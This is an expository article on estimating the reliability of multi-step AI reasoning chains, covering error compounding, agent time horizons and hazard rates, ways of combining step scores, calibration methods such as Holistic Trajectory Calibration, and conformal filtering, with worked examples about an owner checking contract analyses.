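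Exponential decay also applies only when the whole answer has to succeed in one attempt. If each of 100 steps is right with probability 0.95, someone who restarts from the beginning after any error needs 169 full attempts on average. If a perfect checker lets her repeat only the failed step, she needs about 105 single steps. Liu and colleagues prove that with an imperfect checker, the average number of attempts still grows only in proportion to the number of steps, provided the checker accepts correct work often enough and makes fewer false acceptances as the chain gets longer. The main difficulty is then making the checker precise enough.

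#### Errors that lead to more errors

LeCun's formula doesn't account for one error making the next more likely. Akshit Sinha and colleagues tested for this effect in 2025 by changing the record of a model's earlier answers. The more mistakes the record contained, the more often the model got the next step wrong. Liu and colleagues cite this effect, called self-conditioning, as a reason not to pass unchecked results forward. Sinha and colleagues also found that reasoning before each answer reduced the effect.

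The probability that every step in a chain is right depends only on the error rate before the first mistake, so more frequent errors afterward do not push it below (1 − e)ⁿ. Suppose a model errs on 5 percent of steps while everything so far is right and on 20 percent once it has made a mistake. A ten-step chain is then fully right with probability 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60, the same as if the later errors had stayed at 5 percent. But the later errors raise the average error rate, so multiplying the success rates measured separately at each step gives 0.44. Self-conditioning therefore makes the marginal product too low, as in the household tasks. It also makes the conclusion less likely to be right, because a model that keeps making mistakes after the first one is less likely to recover.

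### A half-life for AI agents

METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, records how often agents complete tasks that take people different amounts of time. An agent's time horizon is how long a task takes people when the agent succeeds at it half the time. In a 2025 paper, METR found that this horizon had been doubling about every seven months.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents succeed less often at longer tasks because they have a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Success then declines exponentially with task length, and the agent's time horizon is its half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes a day's work half the time would complete two days' work a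 quarter of the time. If each step is right with probability 0.95, the half-life is about 13.5 steps.

The model can be tested at other success rates. If S is the required chance of success, the longest suitable task is ln(S)/ln(0.5) times the half-life. For 80 percent, this multiplier is 0.32. METR's data for Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave about 0.25 (15 minutes against a half-life of 59 minutes), which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Under the model, a 99 percent chance of success requires a task about 70 times shorter than the half-life.

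Exponential decay describes the shape of the decline in success as tasks get longer, but doesn't determine how long a task has to be before success becomes unlikely. Halving the failure rate doubles the task length at which a model reaches any given success rate, so models can improve steadily over time even if success decays exponentially with task length at each point.

Ord presented the constant rate as a rough description and hadn't compared it formally with other curves. People's success rates in the METR data fell more slowly on long tasks than a constant rate would predict, perhaps because people are better at correcting their mistakes.

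### Falling failure rates and mixed difficulty

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. "Hazard rate" is the term in survival statistics for the chance of failing next, given no failure so far. Newer analyses used the Weibull curve, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is

exp(−(t/s)ᵏ),

where s sets the time scale and k says how the failure rate changes. The rate is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Published fits put k between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and near 0.37 for people.

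Suppose an agent has a horizon of 60 minutes. If k were 0.7 instead of 1, its success rate would rise from 25 to 32 percent on two-hour tasks but fall from 84 to 77 percent on 15-minute tasks. A failure rate that falls during a task therefore improves the agent's results on long tasks, but makes it less suitable for anyone who needs high reliability on short ones.

However, pooling tasks of different difficulty can produce the same curve even when no task has a falling failure rate. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 2 percent chance of failure at every step, and half are hard, with a 20 percent chance. The average failure rate at the first step is 11 percent. Runs on hard tasks tend to fail early, so the surviving runs are increasingly on easy tasks. The failure rate is 4.1 percent among runs that reach step 11 and 2.3 percent among those that reach step 21. Ord had raised this possibility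 in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

Ruiqi Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that whenever the slope parameter of METR's fitted curve is 1 or less, a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can produce exactly the same curve, and so can a mixture of tasks with rising failure rates. In one simulation where the failure rate was constant within every task, a Weibull fit returned a k of 0.53, which looks like a steeply falling failure rate. More data of the same kind can't show how the failure rate changes within a task, because METR's curve compares different tasks and doesn't follow any one task from beginning to end.

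#### What repeated runs add

Running each task more than once helps show whether the failure rate rises during a run. If the rate within a task is constant, two runs of length t are as likely to both succeed as one run of length 2t is to succeed. In the mixed example, both probabilities are 0.34 for two ten-step runs and one 20-step run. They are equal for any mix of easy and hard tasks, as long as the mix is the same at every length. If pairs of short runs both succeed more often than single runs of twice the length, the failure rate must be rising.

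Zhao applied this idea to two public releases of METR's data. The estimates pointed to a rising rate for all five leading models in the older release and nine of ten in the newer one, and the main analyses gave no clear sign of a falling rate for any model. In the newer release, the sign of a rising rate disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks that people had actually been timed on. Zhao also describes an anonymous paper under review that found signs of a rising rate in METR's data after allowing for differences in difficulty.

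All of these estimates assume that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. If longer tasks are harder from the start, success will fall quickly with length even when the failure rate within each task is constant.

### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao tested that assumption with a calculation in which every step can be checked. The model starts with a number and repeatedly multiplies it by one number from a list and adds another. The 24-step version of each problem is the first half of the 48-step version, so the first 24 steps should be equally hard in both.

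Both models did worse on the same early steps when the task was longer. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B made eight runs at each length on 100 problems. It got the first 24 steps right in 87 percent of runs when the task ended there, but in 72 percent when the task continued to step 48. In a later experiment, the chance of an error in steps 19 to 24, given no earlier error, was 1.8 percent in the short task and 13.4 percent in the long one. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps instead of 48.

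The longer lists in the prompt accounted for most of the effect in the first model and about half in the second. Qwen3-8B also did slightly worse on longer sets of calculations in which no step used an earlier result, so passing errors forward can't be the whole explanation.

On at least some of the problems, errors also became more likely in the second half of a long run. If errors had been no more likely in the second half of a 48-step task than in the first, the share of fully correct runs in the first experiment would have been about 50 percentage points higher. This comparison uses two points in the same runs, so it doesn't rely on the assumption about tasks of different lengths.

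*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), which covers 10,664 runs, describes a simpler pattern in which success declines geometrically, meaning that each added step removes about the same proportion of the remaining successes. The steepness of the decline depended almost as much on the kind of task as on the model, and was greatest in a cipher task, where one misapplied edit spoils everything after it. But for the reasons Zhao gives, success rates for whole tasks of different lengths can't by themselves show that the failure rate is constant from step to step within a task.

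No single failure rate fits all this evidence. The rate rose on at least some problems in the controlled calculation, and whether it stayed constant in METR's tasks depends on unverified assumptions. The owner therefore can't square a reliability of 0.60 for ten-step chains to get 0.36 for twenty steps. The first ten steps may be harder when the contract is longer, and the next ten may be harder still, so she needs grades from chains of the length she will use.

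If she must use long chains, she may be able to lower the error rate by restarting partway through. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and presented the remaining steps as a new task, the error rate fell to that of a short task. With a contract, she can have someone verify the result of step 5, then start a new session with only that result and the material the remaining steps need.

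## Other ways to score a whole chain

The product did badly on some recorded runs, so the owner may wonder whether another simple rule would do better. The usual alternatives are the minimum, the mean and the last step's confidence. Suppose a second chain has nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.60, which isn't the last:

| Rule | Nine at 0.99, one at 0.60 | Ten at 0.95 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
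| Product | 0.548 | 0.599 | How likely is it that every step is right, if each confidence assumes that the earlier steps are? |
| Minimum | 0.600 | 0.950 | How reliable could the chain be at best? |
| Mean | 0.951 | 0.950 | What share of the steps should be right? |
| Last step | 0.990 | 0.950 | How likely is the last step to be right? |

The product and the minimum favor the owner's original chain, and the other two favor the chain with the weak step.

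The lowest step probability equals the probability that the whole chain is correct only if the weakest step is wrong whenever any other step is wrong. It is more useful for showing a reviewer which step to check first.

The mean barely reflects the weak step. A chain of 99 steps at 0.99 and one at 0.60 has a mean of 0.986, higher than the ten-step chain's 0.951, although its product is 0.22. The mean is useful if the owner also knows the number of steps. A mean of 0.951 over ten steps implies an average of 0.49 wrong steps per chain, which gives a sum-of-doubts bound of 0.51.

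The last step's confidence is the right score for the whole chain if it estimates the probability that every step is correct or that the final answer is correct. Otherwise, it leaves out the first nine steps of a ten-step chain.

Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, tested the last three rules on agents that stated a confidence at each step. For a standard agent doing household tasks in ALFWorld, the expected calibration error was 0.255 with the minimum, 0.286 with the mean and 0.306 with the last step. On a simulated shopping site, the three errors were almost equal, at 0.329, 0.342 and 0.335. The minimum is never higher than the other two, so it may do better with an overconfident agent just because it is lower. For a version of the shopping agent that reconsidered its doubtful actions, the minimum had the largest error of the three (0.262). The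 study didn't test the product.

### Combining the scores of step graders

Developers of process reward models usually combine step scores to choose the best of several solutions to the same problem, so the combined scores only need to rank the solutions.

In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI multiplied the step scores from a grader trained on human labels for each step. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) notes that earlier work had found the product and the minimum of the step scores about equally good. It also found that using only the last step's score worked poorly for graders trained on human labels but much better for graders trained on automatic labels, such as Math-Shepherd's. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), the last step's score worked better than the product or the minimum for a grader trained on the share of continuations that reach the right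 answer.

These results make sense because a grader trained on labels from continuations forecasts whether the final answer will be right, and its last forecast uses the most information. Suppose it scores one three-step solution 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 as the solver finds a good approach, and another 0.8 at every step. The first solution is more likely to be right because its last score is higher, but the product (0.32 against 0.51) and the minimum (0.5 against 0.8) both favor the second.

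Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, draw the same distinction between judging a step and forecasting the answer. They multiplied step scores to choose among eight solutions to each problem on seven benchmarks. Their two graders trained on continuations reached average accuracies of 65.5 and 64.4 percent, and one trained on human labels reached 64.9 percent. Majority vote beat all three, at 66.2 percent. The human-labeled grader was much better than the others at finding the first wrong step. Its average F1 score, which combines success on flawed and error-free solutions, was 56.5, against 40.2 for the others. Choosing good solutions is therefore a poor test of whether a grader's step scores are right. Zhang and colleagues also found that existing graders often give their lowest score to the final-answer step,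 in which case the minimum score is the same as the last step's score.

Practice still varied in 2026. Jia and colleagues multiply step scores when the grader classifies steps as right or wrong, but take the minimum when it uses another scale. *Grounding the Score* (2026) compared five rules on questions about images and found the geometric mean best or nearly best for choosing among eight solutions. For chains of equal length, the geometric mean gives the same ranking as the product, but it doesn't penalize extra steps. Twenty steps at 0.96 have a lower product than ten at 0.95 (0.44 against 0.60) but a higher geometric mean. This is an advantage if one solution merely spells out the same reasoning in more lines, but if the extra steps bring extra chances of error, the score leaves out that added risk.

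Another option is weighted voting among solutions. *SCAN* (2025) weights each solution's vote by its minimum step score, then adds up the votes for each answer. This did better than taking the single solution with the highest minimum. *CER* (Razghandi, Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) weights votes by the model's confidence in its intermediate results, such as the number at the end of each line. It multiplies token probabilities within a result, then averages over the steps with weights of 1, 2, 3 and so on, so later steps count more. In the chain with one weak step, this average is 0.98 if the 0.60 comes first and 0.92 if it comes last. The method improved accuracy by up to 7.4 percent on mathematics, but the average is not the probability that the chain is right.

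### Scoring each step or the whole response

A scorer can also read the complete chain and give it one number. Mavi, Jaroria and Sun (2025), in *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks*, compared this with scoring each step in the light of the earlier ones and keeping the worst score. They used GSM8K problems, which took about five steps, and CoQA conversations, which contain 13.5 questions on average. These are the AUROC values for detecting a response with any error:

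| Scorer | GSM8K, whole | GSM8K, worst step | CoQA, whole | CoQA, worst step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model fine-tuned to predict errors | 0.843 | 0.907 | 0.689 | 0.952 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.880 | 0.670 | 0.548 | 0.665 |
| Certainty from token probabilities | 0.649 | 0.395 | 0.523 | 0.849 |
| Stated confidence | 0.556 | 0.546 | 0.502 | 0.624 |

Step scoring did better every time on the long conversations, where a single wrong answer is easy to miss. The agent answered 81.2 percent of the questions correctly but got only 16.1 percent of the conversations entirely right. Raising 0.812 to the power of 13.5 gives 0.06, or 6 percent. Clustered errors and the varying lengths of the conversations would each explain some of the difference. On GSM8K the results were mixed. GPT-4.1-mini did much better when it saw the whole solution, and the token-based score did worse than guessing when applied step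 by step. Mavi and colleagues suspect that results from the agent's calculator distorted the agent's token probabilities.

The ranking also changes when scores are judged against the final answer. On 60 of 879 GSM8K problems, the agent reached the right answer despite a flawed step. Measured against final answers, the fine-tuned scorer had an expected calibration error of 0.075 when it scored the whole response and 0.144 when the worst step's score was used. For GPT-4.1-mini, the errors were 0.088 and 0.280. The owner wants to know whether her conclusion is right, so she should try a whole-response score before building anything from step scores.

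### Learning the formula from graded runs

With enough graded runs, she can fit a rule to them instead of choosing one in advance. The fitted forecast in the four-question chains did this with five inputs. Holistic Trajectory Calibration, a method from *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026), uses far more.

The method needs the log-probability of every token the agent writes. It reduces these to 48 features, which describe how confidence changes between steps, how steady it is within a step, its level at the first and last steps, and the length of the run. A logistic regression then gives each feature x a weight w and adds a constant b:

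confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁x₁ + … + w₄₈x₄₈ + b.

A reduced version sets the weights of less useful features to zero. Training requires a label for whether each run succeeded, but no grades for individual steps. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, supplied these labels and agreed with human experts 90 to 95 percent of the time. Most of the datasets had 500 runs. In tests with 100 to 400 runs, the method was more stable than neural networks.

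Here are results on simple factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science (GPQA) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE):

| Method | ECE: SimpleQA | ECE: GPQA | ECE: HLE | AUROC: SimpleQA | AUROC: GPQA | AUROC: HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last step's token confidence | 0.101 | 0.424 | 0.686 | 0.699 | 0.614 | 0.604 |
| The same, with temperature scaling | 0.071 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.698 | 0.610 | 0.628 |
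| Holistic Trajectory Calibration, reduced | 0.068 | 0.102 | 0.031 | 0.752 | 0.706 | 0.644 |

The large drop from 0.436 to 0.031 on HLE comes from an uneven comparison. Temperature scaling can't lower a high confidence below 0.5, which is still far too high on an exam where most answers are wrong. The constant b can lower every confidence at once, which alone could account for much of the improvement. The rise in AUROC on GPQA is better evidence that the 48 features contain useful information. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare their method with the product or the minimum.

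A formula fitted on one kind of task can fail on another. When the formula was trained on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and applied to HLE, its calibration error was 0.504. Its AUROC was 0.645, as good as after training on HLE itself, so it still ranked runs equally well, but its confidence values were far off. A general version was trained on seven datasets and tested on an eighth, GAIA, which contains tasks for AI assistants. Its calibration error was 0.118, lower than the 0.142 after training on GAIA itself, but its Brier score of 0.245 was only slightly better than the 0.25 from giving every run a confidence of 0.5.

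### Modeling how errors carry over

*Probabilistic Chain-of-Thought* (Saravanakumar, Wesenie and colleagues) models the dependence between steps with a hidden Markov model. Each step has a hidden state, right or wrong, that depends on the state of the previous step. The model takes the step confidences as imperfect evidence about these hidden states.

In this invented example, the first step is right with probability 0.95. Each later step is right with probability 0.95 if the previous step was right and 0.10 if it was wrong. Right steps get high confidence 90 percent of the time, and wrong steps get it 50 percent of the time.

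| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | High | Low | High |
| Probability of being right, from the evidence so far | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Probability of being right, from all the evidence | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The forward-backward algorithm produces both rows of probabilities. Its forward pass carries uncertainty from each step to the next, so step 3 gets only 0.81, although its raw confidence is as high as step 1's. The backward pass then uses later evidence to revise the probabilities of earlier steps. The high confidence at step 3 raises step 2 from 0.71 to 0.80, while low confidence there would have lowered it to 0.39.

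The same model gives a probability of 0.78 that all three steps are right. Multiplying the three probabilities in the last row would give a lower figure, 0.61, because they are marginal probabilities and the steps tend to fail together.

The owner needs graded steps to estimate the model's probabilities for her own chains. Some algorithms can estimate them from ungraded confidences, but the hidden state then might not represent whether a step is right. The model also assumes that each step depends only on the one before it, which is doubtful if step 9 uses a figure from step 2.

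Saravanakumar and colleagues report that their method had 76 percent less calibration error than the best simple rule they tested on GSM8K and the competition problems in MATH. When they used the probabilities to decide which steps the model should reconsider, accuracy rose by 14.7 percentage points and the number of tokens doubled. The 76 percent figure is relative, so it doesn't show how much error remains. A fall from 0.40 to about 0.10 and a fall from 0.04 to about 0.01 are both reductions of about 76 percent.

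#### Recurrent Confidence Chain

Mao and Venkat (2026), in *Recurrent Confidence Chain*, carry confidence forward with a simpler rule. The method needs token probabilities and the model's internal representations of the tokens, so it suits open models. For each step, it selects the tokens most closely related to the previous step and averages their probabilities to get q_i. It then updates a running score:

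p_i = δ × q_i + (1 − δ) × p_{i−1}, with p_1 = q_1.

The last score is the confidence in the answer. The method needs no training, but choosing δ requires graded answers. The best values of δ were mostly between 0.2 and 0.6.

The new method had a calibration error of 3.6 percent for the open model Qwen3-8B on Chinese college-entrance mathematics, compared with 10.1 percent for the best existing method. It also had the lowest error in two of the three other combinations of model and dataset. In the third, Gemma3-12B on questions about cause and effect, an existing method did slightly better (10.1 percent against 11.0 percent).

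The rule is a weighted average in which each new step reduces the weight of the earlier ones. With δ at 0.4, the chain with one weak step scores 0.83 if the 0.60 step comes last, 0.98 if it is step 5 and 0.99 if it is step 2. Mao and Venkat wanted to stop early doubts from being hidden by later confidence, but at this setting an early doubt has almost no effect on a ten-step score. The low calibration errors show that the average level of the scores suited those test questions, but they are weak evidence that the score would expose a fatal mistake at step 2.

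#### Several agents

When several agents pass messages to one another, one message can rest on many others. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, calculate the doubt r about each message from its own doubt u and the doubts about the messages it used:

r = 1 − (1 − u) × the product of (1 − α × r_p) over all earlier messages p that it used.

Here α is the chance that the agent accepts a wrong message instead of challenging it. If α is 1 and each message uses only the previous one, the rule reduces to the product of the confidences. With an α of 0.8 and a doubt of 0.05 per step, the confidence after ten steps is 0.81, because later agents catch some errors.

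The method needs no graded runs. In systems of four agents, it improved AUROC by an average of 6.1 percent over the original confidences, though in a few cases it made the ranking worse. The formula treats errors in different messages as independent. If two messages repeat the same mistake from one source, each with a doubt of 0.10, the formula counts the risk twice and gives a combined doubt of 0.19.

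### Judging steps only from accepted premises

You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, offer a statistical guarantee with a method called ARES. It relies on an entailment model, usually a language model, that estimates the probability that a claim follows from given premises. ARES works through the chain many times:

1. It starts with the facts given in the problem.
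2. It asks the entailment model how likely the next step is to follow from the premises accepted so far.
3. It adds the step to the premises with that probability, and otherwise leaves it out.
4. It repeats this to the end of the chain, then averages each step's probability over all the runs.

In the apple problem, the line "4 × 15 = 50" might get a probability of 0.02. The next line, "50 − 10 = 40", has no accepted premise for the 50 in the other 98 percent of runs, so it also scores about 0.02. A judge that assumed the first line was correct would have approved the second.

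Each ARES score already includes the uncertainty about earlier steps. If each of the ten steps needs the one before it, and the entailment model gives 0.95 whenever that step is available and 0 otherwise, the tenth score is 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60. Multiplying the ten scores would count the uncertainty about early steps more than once.

The guarantee concerns the number of runs. For m steps, if

N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²),

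then with probability at least 1 − δ, every average is within ε of the value that infinitely many runs would give. Ten steps, an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 0.1 require 265 runs. The only randomness it covers is the random acceptance of premises for this one chain. It assumes nothing about the accuracy of the entailment model and therefore promises nothing about it. If the model wrongly approves every step with probability 1, all the scores are exactly 1 after a single run, and the guarantee holds. You and colleagues acknowledge that poor calibration of the entailment model makes the scores unreliable.

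ARES detected errors best on artificial logic problems, built for its paper so that one missing rule spoils later steps. With GPT-4o-mini, its F1 score there was 0.90, compared with 0.63 for a judge that saw the whole chain, and it stayed at 0.89 or above on chains of up to 50 steps. On existing benchmarks the advantage mostly disappeared. ARES scored 0.640 on one, where the best rival scored 0.643, and 0.708 on another, where the best rival scored 0.699. Setting the cutoff that turns scores into verdicts also requires steps already graded for correctness.

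### Keeping only the claims that pass

Conformal prediction methods use graded cases to set a cutoff with a known error rate. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) applies them to chains by deleting doubtful claims. An earlier method judged each claim separately, so it could delete a step that later steps relied on. The newer method prevents this by using a graph of which claims depend on which.

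The procedure splits a response into claims, and GPT-4o draws a graph of which claims depend on which. Each claim gets a risk score based on how rarely it appears in five alternative responses. The method removes every claim that scores above a cutoff, along with any claim that depends on a removed one. For each response in a calibration set, human graders find how high the cutoff can go before an error remains. With 99 graded responses and a target of 90 percent of responses without errors, the method picks a cutoff that leaves no errors in at least 90 of them and applies it to new responses.

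The method guarantees that a new filtered response is "coherently factual" with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the chosen error rate. A response is coherently factual if every remaining claim follows from the claims before it, the question and accepted background knowledge. The probability is an average over random draws of both the calibration set and the new question. The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the new case comes from the same source as the graded ones and could have appeared anywhere among them. It also depends on the graders' standard for what follows from what. A bad graph doesn't break the guarantee if people grade the filtered responses directly, but it can make the method delete more claims than necessary.

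On MATH, the filter reached 90 percent while keeping close to 80 percent of the claims.

None of this gives the owner a probability for her conclusion. If half her contracts always pass without error and the other half do so 80 percent of the time, the average is 90 percent, but no individual contract has that probability. The true rate also depends on the particular calibration set. With 99 graded responses, it typically differs from 90 percent by about three percentage points.

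The filter may also delete the conclusion, since even an empty response satisfies the guarantee. At the 90 percent setting, 64 percent of the error-free responses still contained a correct final answer. Out of 100 filtered responses, about 58 of the 90 error-free ones would have a correct final answer. If the other ten all end in a wrong answer, 58 of the 68 remaining final answers, or 85 percent, would be correct.

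### Choosing a method

The choice depends first on what the number is for, then on which grades and model outputs the owner can get.

| She needs | She has | Method |
|---|---|---|
| A ranking | Stated step confidences only | Minimum, with the weakest step reviewed first |
| A ranking | A step grader | Last score if it forecasts the answer, product or minimum if it judges steps |
| An estimate | No graded runs | Confidence in the whole conclusion or the product, as a rough guess only |
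| An estimate | 50 to 100 graded runs | One score, corrected with two fitted constants |
| An estimate | Several hundred graded runs and token probabilities | Holistic Trajectory Calibration or a similar regression |
| A lower bound | Measured accuracy for each step | Sum of doubts, with allowances for miscalibration |
| A lower bound | A checker with a known limit on its error rate after any correct prefix | Product of floors |
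| A lower bound | Graded whole chains | A one-sided limit on the share that succeed |
| A mostly reliable text | Graded responses from the same source | Conformal filtering |

Chain length can rule out some of these methods. Adding up the doubts is useless for twenty steps at 0.95, because they total 1. For long chains, it is better to grade whole runs of the same length or restart from checked results.

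Whichever estimate she prefers, she should set aside some graded runs and compare Brier scores on them. The comparison should include the product of the step probabilities, a whole-response score and the plain success rate for chains of that length. She should use the success rate if no other estimate scores better.

Her contract breaks even at 0.90. Suppose her chosen method gives 60 of the reserved conclusions a confidence of 0.90 or more, and 56 of them are true. The estimated success rate is 0.93, which is enough to sign if she is satisfied with coming out ahead on average. The one-sided 95 percent lower limit is about 0.85, so if she needs assurance that the rate is above 0.90, she has to grade more conclusions first.
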